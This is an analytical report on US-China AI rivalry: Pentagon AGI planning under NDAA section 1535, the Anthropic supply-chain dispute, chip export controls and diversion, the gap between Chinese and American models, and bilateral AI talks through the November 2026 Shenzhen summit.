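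Rhodium Group expects the state to keep focusing its investment on chips rather than frontier laboratories, even if it invests more aggressively. Kong and Li similarly describe China's strategy as putting applications first, unlike an American race for AGI. But both applications and AGI need chips, so a government that wanted AGI and could not buy enough Nvidia processors would also put most of its money into chip factories.

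DeepSeek's finances are a better test of what the state wants. Its founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models" (Stan 2026, *China’s AI financing gap*). The national AI fund had put less than 1 billion yuan into DeepSeek, though it had more than 54 billion yuan whose use it had not disclosed. If the leadership thought building AGI first was urgent, it could have offered much more.

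The fund may have made investments it hasn't announced, and Liang may not have wanted a large state shareholder. Money would also help him less while advanced chips are scarce, so the chip fund may do more for DeepSeek's next model than further investment from the AI fund would.

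## Military and intelligence planning

US law requires the military to prepare for AGI but provides no money or staff for the work. In 2026, the Pentagon's leaders seemed much more interested in using existing commercial models. The Chinese military also plans heavily for AI, but its public priorities do not depend on AGI.

### What section 1535 requires

Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA required the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's copy of the text lists 13 posts on the committee. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, co-chair it. The other members are the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard, four under secretaries, and the department's chief digital and AI officer. One of the under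 secretaries, Emil Michael, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force.

The committee must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or achieve AGI
- forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from frontier models and agents to brain-like chips
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI
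- work out how advanced AI would affect commanders and military networks
- draw up a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals
- devise ways to defend against an adversary's AI, including AGI

As part of the strategy, the committee must assess whether people could override an AI system by technical or other means. The law does not require every system to have an override, and it calls for human decision-making only "to the extent practical".

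The law does not define AGI, but a very similar Senate bill did. In *S. 2604* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" and defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explained the final version using a definition from IBM.

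Congress made other changes to Rounds's proposal. Rounds wanted a strategy for adopting AGI, possibly funded by loans or purchase commitments. The final law omits those funding methods and adds the passages on human override and a requirement to meet at least every three months. Rounds also asked about adversaries' progress "towards the goal" of achieving AGI, which presumes that they are pursuing it. The final law's phrase "any pursuit" leaves open whether China is trying to build AGI at all. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project had assumed that it was.

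### Whether the committee has met

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign that Hegseth had set up the committee, or that it had met, by 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline. The law doesn't require him to announce either, so the committee may be working in private. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested that it look at competition with China.

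Even if the members started on time, they are required to meet only three or four times before their report is due on 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that such busy people will pass the work to subordinates, who could write an acceptable report but couldn't settle arguments between the services. After the report is due, the committee will continue until the end of 2027, but it doesn't have to produce anything else.

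Section 1535 is good evidence that some members of Congress take AGI seriously, but much weaker evidence of the Pentagon's views, because the Pentagon did not have to propose any of it.

### The proposal to track Chinese AGI work

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a far more demanding provision for the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the chief digital and AI officer run an "AGI Preparedness Initiative", including a permanent cell to monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI and advanced AI for military and intelligence purposes.

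The cell would draw on secret reporting from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. It would keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programmes, with their key people, suppliers and likely timelines, and write a classified assessment at least once a year. It would also judge whether American technology controls were slowing China down. Its focus on military and intelligence applications is a weakness, because China's strongest models come from companies and the first signs of a Chinese AGI might well appear in a commercial product.

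The rest of the initiative resembles planning for a nuclear emergency. Officials would run wargames and write crisis plans covering AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. They would consider protecting the most dangerous systems with rules like those for nuclear weapons secrets. They would also study the value, size, location and chain of command of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build AGI. Such a project would be closer to the original Manhattan Project than the commission's proposal, but Harrigan asked only for a study.

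| Text | Definition of AGI | Main task for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Plan how to adopt AGI and counter an adversary's |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | None | Plan how to adopt, govern and counter advanced AI, including AGI |
| Harrigan's amendment, June 2026 | Matches or exceeds human experts in many domains, including hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement | Track China, prepare for crises, study a government AGI project |

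Harrigan's definition is the most useful of these for a military planner, because testers could check a model against each domain. It is also the furthest from ordinary usage, because a system that could do every office job but couldn't help with weapons or hacking might not qualify.

The amendment appears to have failed. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July (House Republicans, 2026) and released a new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December. The part of the new text where Harrigan wanted his section has nothing on AGI, though negotiators could have moved some of his ideas elsewhere, such as the attached intelligence bill. The Senate released its own version the same day, and the two still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences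 Remain* (2026).

Other proposals for the bill dealt with AI that the military already has or could soon buy. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a system for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models quickly. An amendment that the House Rules Committee listed for debate in July would require a strategy for spreading AI across the department and its suppliers.

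### The Pentagon's AI strategy and budget

Hegseth set out his own priorities in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026, three weeks after section 1535 became law. He wrote that "Speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. A commander might accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed in software that drafts supply orders. Doing so would be much riskier with a system that could outplan its operators, which is the kind of system the steering committee is supposed to consider.

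The Pentagon wants to become an "AI-first fighting force" and has signed contracts with several AI companies to bring their products into the military, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August officials added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini. Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, had given Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures and asked for models from more than one company.

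In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Pentagon said the office's mission and existing programmes would not change (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Some experts told the military press that the new term was more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

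Oversight of military AI has grown more slowly than its use. The Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of military AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (cited in Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

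Another section of the fiscal 2026 NDAA requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this definition could exclude some of the most powerful models, which may have only a few users.

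The Pentagon's spending on AI is hard to estimate because the software is often part of a larger programme for drones, sensors or missile defence. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, the Senate's bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, including $47.2 billion for extra munitions. The munitions alone would cost about one and a half times as much as the Stargate campus in Abilene, so the Pentagon, unlike the Energy Department, could afford its own frontier laboratory if Congress agreed. It buys access to companies' models instead, which suggests that its leaders don't yet think they need one.

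### The dispute with Anthropic

The contract dispute with Anthropic reveals more than the memo does about how much control the department wants over frontier models. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the dispute became public in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label governments usually give to suppliers whose products a foreign power might tamper with.

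Courts have disagreed about the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

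The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any company that sells access to a model and can still retrain it or alter its safeguards. Commanders who rely on a model to plan operations won't want its maker to change it during a war. This worry will probably grow as models do more military work. The surest remedy would be for the Pentagon to keep its own copies of the models or build its own models. The argument that won in court is therefore also a reason to pursue the project Harrigan wanted to study.

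Officials could reply that they objected only to a company setting the limits. Pentagon directive 3000.09 already requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". However, it doesn't require a person to control each shot, and the deputy secretary can waive its reviews when the military need is urgent. The department can also rewrite the directive more easily than it could have changed a contractual promise to Anthropic, and NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days.

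Anger probably played a part as well, as the California ruling suggests. But the White House worried that spring about Anthropic's limited compute, which suggests that some officials wanted to use its models more. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wants the final say over how it uses AI, which doesn't necessarily mean that it expects AGI, since generals would also refuse to let a tank manufacturer restrict how they used its tanks.

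### "Intelligentised" warfare in China

Chinese military doctrine describes modernisation as three overlapping processes. Mechanisation gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA) its vehicles, ships and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through sensors and networks. "Intelligentisation" adds AI. In an intelligentised war, software would combine data from satellites, radar and drones, suggest targets to a commander, and direct groups of unmanned vehicles that could keep working even if the enemy jammed their radio links. The PLA hopes to make decisions faster than its opponent can react to them.

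The 15th Five-Year Plan gives priority to the PLA's shift to "intelligentised" warfare. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, by Nishanth P, lists the plan's emphases as AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, networked information infrastructure and emerging technologies. None of these requires AGI. For example, a drone can choose its own route and target but be unable to do anything else.

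The plan's clause on general AI is outside its passages on defence. It remains unclear whether any other public Chinese military text sets out plans for AGI, as distinct from autonomy, sensing and command software. An officer's article about how AGI might change war would not settle the question, because such articles don't commit the leadership to anything. A text comparable to section 1535 would have to assign a named body to prepare for AGI, preferably with a deadline.

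Chinese intelligence officials pay attention to American frontier models. In September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about Mythos because he was worried about hacking. American officials had the same worry, which does not require a belief in AGI.

### What may be secret

The most relevant programmes in both countries may be classified. The steering committee's findings on adversaries' AGI work would be the best evidence of how Washington sees China, but they may be in the report's classified annex. American intelligence agencies may already have a cell like the one Harrigan proposed, since they don't need a new law to study a rival's technology. Outsiders have little chance of correcting the agencies if they have misjudged China's progress.

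Public evidence suggests that the American military is more interested in AGI than the Chinese military, but this may be misleading. Section 1535 is public because Congress passes laws in public. The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, could give the same instructions in an unpublished internal document.

Either military could also adapt a model that a company had already trained for use in war or espionage. This would require far less equipment than training a new model, so it would be easier to hide. The weights of several of the best Chinese models are free to download.

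## Chip controls, Chinese self-reliance and the gap between the two countries' models

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has tried to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Even so, Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of American ones, partly because they can often use restricted chips.

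### What the controls cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of calculations a chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. Multiplying by the bits prevents a maker from lowering the score by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some slower chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area also need one, because a buyer could otherwise make up for the lower speed by buying more of them.

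The controls on chipmaking cover equipment, parts and software for making advanced processors and memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. But Chinese factories have many older machines and can use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips.

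The US government has repeatedly changed its limits on chip exports to China. At first they depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made a chip with slower connections, the H800, and sold it to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further limits on chipmaking and on foreign-made products.

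In its last week, the Biden administration issued another rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and restricted exports of some model weights. The government never enforced it. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

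### Licensed sales of the H200

In January 2026 the administration opened the door to a much better chip. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Previously they presumed that they would refuse. The limits admit Nvidia's H200, which has better memory than the H100 but about the same TPP, and exclude its newer Blackwell chips. The exporter must certify that:

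- the sale will not delay orders from American customers
- China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample before export

The looser policy applies only to chips exported from the United States. Nvidia's supplier makes them in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on the way to China. The US government can then collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why officials chose an import tariff.

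Few Nvidia H200 chips reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Beijing was also holding back deliveries by requiring its own import licences.

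ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips under its American licence, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Those chips were to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

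Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, with 8% of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates for the Stargate campus in Abilene. The tariff on these sales would have raised at most about $600 million. The future of the licensing arrangement is now in doubt, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

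### Rented and smuggled compute

In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded American companies that they already needed a licence to sell restricted chips to a Chinese-owned firm anywhere in the world. But the same firm could rent time on those chips from a data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it doesn't say what they are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, thinks this training may have happened outside China.

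The bureau tried to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H200s, in one data centre or several that operate as one. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

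The bureau now also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks chips sent there are especially likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The change seems to have had quick effects. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. The paper also reports that banks have suspended loans for related projects.

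Nanos and colleagues, who write for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 GW of power have ended up in China. That is nearly twice the power now available for computing at Abilene. Part of their evidence is that the server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China. Taiwan records exports by the country it ships to, whereas China records imports by the country where they were made, even if they came through another country.

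Many of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China, but those that arrive through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000–450,000 each, the price of an AI server. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices are strong evidence of large-scale diversion. The 1.5 GW total is less certain because it also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

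Chinese companies can still, for example, legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because its chips never leave the country. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, Tang (2026) describes Senate bills that would tighten the controls further, including one that would let Congress review chip licences.

A scandal may explain the timing of the November rule better than any new view of AI. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company suspected of diverting chips to China. He was back by early December. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the department as rushing to put the rule in place without the usual prior public consultation. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing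 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for a regulator to say of its own rule. This announcement and Kessler's reported hurry to approve H200s suggest that officials disagree about how much compute China should have.

### Why chips might decide who reaches AGI

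Models have generally improved fairly predictably as developers have trained them with more compute. Laboratories also need compute for research, because they have to run many experiments to find out which ideas work. If AI systems take over much of that research, compute will also limit how many of these systems a laboratory can run at once. A country with more chips could then build better AI, use it to speed up research, and pull further ahead. On this theory, denying China chips preserves an American lead when it matters most.

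If American laboratories have R times as much compute as Chinese ones, and larger clusters and better algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by g each year, the Chinese laboratories are ln R ÷ ln g years behind. With R at 5, roughly the ratio of the two countries' spending, and g at 10, a figure made up for illustration, the lag is about eight months. Doubling the American advantage would lengthen it only to a year. When effective compute grows this fast, even severe chip controls produce only a short lead, although a great deal might happen in eight months if AI were improving itself.

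The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Chinese laboratories are short of compute more than they are short of ideas, data or skilled people.
- The controls keep enough chips away from them to make a difference.
- They can't copy the leaders' results, either by stealing model weights or by distillation.
- AGI arrives before China can make enough good chips of its own.

Supporters and critics of the controls probably differ most on the last assumption. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 should care a lot about a temporary chip shortage in China, even if it pushes the country to build a strong chip industry by 2035, while someone who expects AGI in 2045 might well prefer to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

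Official texts justify the controls on narrower grounds. The November rule cites models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and does not mention AGI. But its exemption for recommendation systems shows that officials are aiming at advanced models rather than at Chinese AI in general. The H200 licences are harder to reconcile with the theory that compute will decide who reaches AGI first, because a government sure of that would be unlikely to allow sales to its main rival in return for a 25% tariff. Huang has argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", but Nvidia also stood to make billions from the sales.

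### Beijing's response

The 15th Five-Year Plan doesn't say what its "extraordinary measures" for chips and other technologies will be. Trivium China looks for clues in an article that the Party newspaper Study Times published alongside the plan. The article cited America's CHIPS and Science Act, "Project Genesis" and the European Chips Act as examples of unconventional policy, and listed legislation, massive subsidies and local production requirements among the methods. Officials could easily read this as permission to use the same methods. The government's March 2026 work report also made semiconductors a "pillar industry", a label that usually brings subsidies, cheap credit and state orders.

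According to Trivium China, Beijing wants both to catch up with foreign chips and to "leapfrog" to new kinds that nobody sells yet. The consultancy found no explicit order for a sweeping replacement of foreign chips, and it doubts that the state can shorten development cycles much. The leadership will have to wait for companies such as SMIC, which makes processors, and CXMT, which makes memory. More money from the national chip fund can't quickly change that.

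Chinese companies publish little about how many AI chips they make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Production has probably grown since. American licences reportedly allowed ByteDance and Tencent a combined 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. James thinks the H200 came too late to win back the Chinese market from domestic chips, though the domestic chips' share also rose because Nvidia was largely absent.

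Beijing refused most H200 deliveries even after Washington approved them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. The refusal hurt Chinese laboratories, which are short of compute, so it is quite good evidence that the leadership puts independence ahead of speed. If the leadership expected AGI within two years, it would presumably have taken every H200 it could get. But Beijing may also have felt able to refuse because Chinese companies were already using better chips abroad.

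China also has leverage. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. In September 2025 the US extended its trade blacklists to subsidiaries of the companies on them, and China then announced broad new controls on rare earths. The two governments later agreed to suspend both measures for a year. In November 2026, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the US suspension until 10 January 2027. China's leverage has limits, however, since it did not stop the administration from publishing its rule on rented compute a week after that extension.

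Efficient open-weight models are another way to cope with scarce chips. When other companies run a downloaded model on their own hardware, its developer doesn't have to supply the compute. Chinese models are also cheap to rent. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output, half of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5.

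### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed American ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models on general benchmarks | 93 days |
| Mozilla report, covered by Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models with frontier American ones | About 4 months |
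| 佘, October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models, after Kimi K3's release in July | About 4 months, down from over a year |
| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Open-weight with closed models in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match a score that a closed model had reached earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi was less far behind, so Moonshot is ahead of American companies at making models that anyone can download, despite having worse access to chips. But this is only weak evidence of which country has the best AI, because many of the strongest American laboratories don't publish their models' weights, and a closed Chinese model could also be ahead of Kimi.

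Epoch AI's estimate is longer partly because it measures a different skill and partly because it was published a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. A measured gap grows whenever an American company releases a better model and shrinks suddenly when a Chinese company catches up. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Chinese releases attracted little notice for two months before October, and that people were asking whether Chinese models were finished. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the open-weight models' deficit on a widely used index from 12 points to three. According to Willison, it was behind Claude Opus 5.5 but two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

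The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of its own time and can no longer separate good models once they all score highly. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, so a gap in hacking may partly reflect caution. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that Chinese models still trail on some benchmarks but cost much less.

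These estimates exclude unreleased models. American laboratories have stronger systems in private, including some that recently found weaknesses in widely used encryption. For AGI, these private models matter more than public ones because laboratories would use them to build their successors. If US officials delay the public release of an American model by a month, the measured gap can also shrink by up to a month without any progress in China. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but they are probably holding back less because they have less compute.

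### Slower models or faster independence

Jin and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on how Chinese developers responded to the controls. They examined forks, which are copies of a software project that other developers can modify, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks. The difference was largest when the US government restricted advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute.

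The study found an association but does not establish that the controls caused the change, because China's government had promoted open-source software since at least 2015 and interest in language models was rising quickly in the same years. Forks measure developers' interest, not the quality of the models. The findings fit the claim that the controls encouraged an open Chinese ecosystem, but they can't show how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips.

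The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is the trouble companies take to get round them. They would not smuggle servers or rent Blackwells in Malaysia if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. 佘, who admires Kimi, concedes that Chinese laboratories are at a disadvantage in compute and money. Without the controls there might have been no gap at all, so a gap of only three months doesn't refute the claim that they slowed China.

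It might also show that laboratories can follow the leaders with much less compute, for example by distillation. American companies and agencies stepped up their campaign against distillation in the autumn. 佘 takes Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress since then as direct evidence that Chinese models don't depend entirely on distillation, and Moonshot attributes the gains of the earlier Kimi K3 to original design work. But Moonshot could have collected American models' answers before the defences improved. If distillation matters a lot, controls on access to American models would protect the American lead better than controls on chips.

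The controls also plausibly hastened China's self-reliance in chips, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. When Washington offered Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing turned most of them away, so relaxing the controls now would probably not end its drive for self-reliance. Still, the controls may have given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia in open competition.

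Chip controls could slow China's progress in models now and still lead to a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s. The November rule may help test the first effect. If officials enforce it and the gap between the two countries' models widens during 2027, that will suggest that rented American chips were keeping Chinese laboratories close behind. If the gap stays at a few months, compute probably matters less to a follower than the theory assumes, or Chinese companies have found another way to get it.

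## Talks between the two governments and their rival proposals for global rules

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for their third summit of the year. By then their governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not published any limit on what either country may build, and their accounts of the talks often differed.

### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

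Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. According to the New York Times article *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, the two countries' leaders had never publicly acknowledged the subject before. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, supported by the agencies that regulate AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady relations, while Washington treated them as a security matter.

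The Americans wanted to discuss the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to discuss US export controls. Both governments called the meeting constructive, but they issued no joint statement. Officials had described it as the first of several, but no others followed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to Trump's return to office in early 2025. But Biden's officials didn't hold a second round in the eight months before then, so the disagreement over the agenda probably contributed too.

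At their last meeting, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI. It may also have been the easiest to make, since presumably neither leader wanted to give that decision to a machine. Neither government has detailed how it would carry out the commitment.

### From Beijing to Washington

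Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced this, but Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, which he said were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

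The Fudan article observes that this wording shifts the subject from rivalry between the two states to a threat they share. The wording also leaves out anything the two governments might do with AI themselves. The article quotes Bessent as wanting to put "U.S. values" into AI models and spread them to the world, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

China Daily's *Consensus reached on key issues* (2026) reports that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks in New York on 20 September. Economic officials had replaced the diplomats and security staff who took part in 2024. The two men have more influence with their presidents, but neither runs an agency that tests models.

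*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents and that the talks did not cover chip controls. Leaving out chip controls avoided a repeat of the argument in Geneva. The official Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention an alert system.

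Xi agreed to the idea within a week, during his state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' texts side by side. Both establish a dialogue on "risks and benefits", promise another round by the end of November, and provide for a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it "AI". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but China's text doesn't confirm this. The dialogue covers all kinds of AI, so its American name doesn't show that the governments are negotiating about superintelligence.

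Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) adds that the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The article does not connect the memorandum to AI, but such communication could help if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned near the other side's forces.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

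*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting nine days later. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

Bessent claimed much more, calling an agreement on military AI one of the trip's major achievements in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention it, but Xi may still have agreed, since the Chinese account of the New York talks also left out the alert system that he accepted days later. Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The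 second version would let a commander order an attack and leave drones to choose the targets, so both militaries could probably accept it without changing their plans.

Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue, which both governments had promised for November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump uses the term loosely, so this is weak evidence that AGI was on the agenda.

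| Meeting | Who led | What they agreed | Loss of control or AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi | To discuss AI risks | None reported |
| Geneva, May 2024 | US security council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Nothing specific | None reported |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Only for nuclear weapons |
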